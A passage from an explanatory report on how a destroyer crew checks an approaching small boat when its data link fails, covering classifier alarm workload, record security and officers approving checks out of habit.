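| 2 min, 5 miles | "Unknown, approaching fast" | TAO asks nearby ships by voice whether a friendly patrol boat is due | Radio call in the local language | Captain takes charge; no force involved | Questions and answers |
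| 4 min, 4 miles | No change | Helicopter crew describes the boat by voice | Siren, lights and flares | Captain has a gun made ready; no force involved | Voice report and local video |
| 6 min, 3 miles | No change | Lookouts and helicopter crew compare what they see | Shots into the water well ahead of the boat | Captain, under orders issued before the link failed | Shots and the boat's response |
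| 8 min, 2 miles | No change | Captain reviews the reports and what is still unknown | Final radio call | Captain alone, on the same ground as before | Decision, reasons and missing information |

When a captain can't reach headquarters, the legal test and the warnings stay the same. The captain keeps the right of self-defence but gains no wider right to fire. However, if headquarters has reserved the decision to defend merchant ships, the captain could be unable to protect a tanker under attack, so the orders should specify beforehand what happens when contact is lost.

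The missing data link is also a reason for more doubt, because the boat could belong to a partner navy whose position would normally appear on the display. USS Gettysburg had lost its link only hours before its crew shot down a friendly jet. If the destroyer's classifier kept showing "hostile, 95%" without indicating that its data was stale, it would be more dangerous than one that stopped working. If the screen shows "unknown", the crew has to rely on its own eyes, which it will do better if it has practised.

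### What the procedures cost

The boat gets half a mile closer with every minute spent checking. The best remedy is to run checks at the same time, with the radio operator calling the boat while the helicopter inspects it, and to do the slow work before the ship sails. This works for one boat, but if eight approach from different directions, a single helicopter can't inspect them all, and the captain may have to judge some of them with very little evidence. More helicopters, more escorts or a route farther from the coast would help, but no known procedure gives each of the eight as much attention as the single boat received.

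A crew's workload depends partly on how the classifier is set. If 400 small boats pass the destroyer in a day and the classifier flags 5% of them, the crew has 20 alarms to check. At eight minutes each, that takes 160 minutes. If someone lowers the threshold so that the classifier flags 15%, the crew has 60 alarms, which take eight hours. Babick describes watch teams working six hours on and six off for weeks, so they would soon start to skip checks. Blycha and colleagues propose a limit on how often their software refers decisions to a person. When referrals exceed the limit, the system is allowed to do less or a second approver joins in. A classifier's alarms are harder to cap, because raising the threshold may cause it to miss an attacker. None of the three frameworks gives the number of alarms a tired crew can check properly, so a navy would have to measure this in its own exercises.

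The records are also valuable to an enemy. They could reveal how far the destroyer's camera can see, which boats the classifier mislabels as fishing boats and how long the captain waits before firing. Sending them ashore during a mission could also give away the ship's position. The crew can encrypt the records, keep them aboard and transfer them in port. The navy can also store the names, times and reasons for a decision separately from sensor details, so that investigators can read about the decision without wide access to the sensor details.

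Blycha and colleagues would record a "digest" of the data behind each decision. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator can use it to confirm that the original data is intact, while an enemy who captures only the digest learns almost nothing about the sensors. But if the only copy of the data sinks with the ship, investigators can't recover it from the digest. No general rule settles whether to send records early or stay hidden, so the captain has to decide based on the danger at the time.

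Officers can also start clicking through checks out of habit. Making them type a reason may help until they start pasting in the same sentence each time. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture would record an approval given without thought but wouldn't prevent it.

A navy can at least find out whether this is happening by planting wrong labels in training. If an officer really examines only half the labels, and would catch any error they examined, the chance of catching all ten planted errors is

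0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

Ten planted errors would therefore expose the habit almost every time. Instructors should plant them in a simulator or a clearly separated training mode, because a false contact during a real patrol could get someone killed. However, officers who know they are in a simulator may check more carefully than they would at the end of a six-hour watch, and no known test removes that difference without adding danger at sea.
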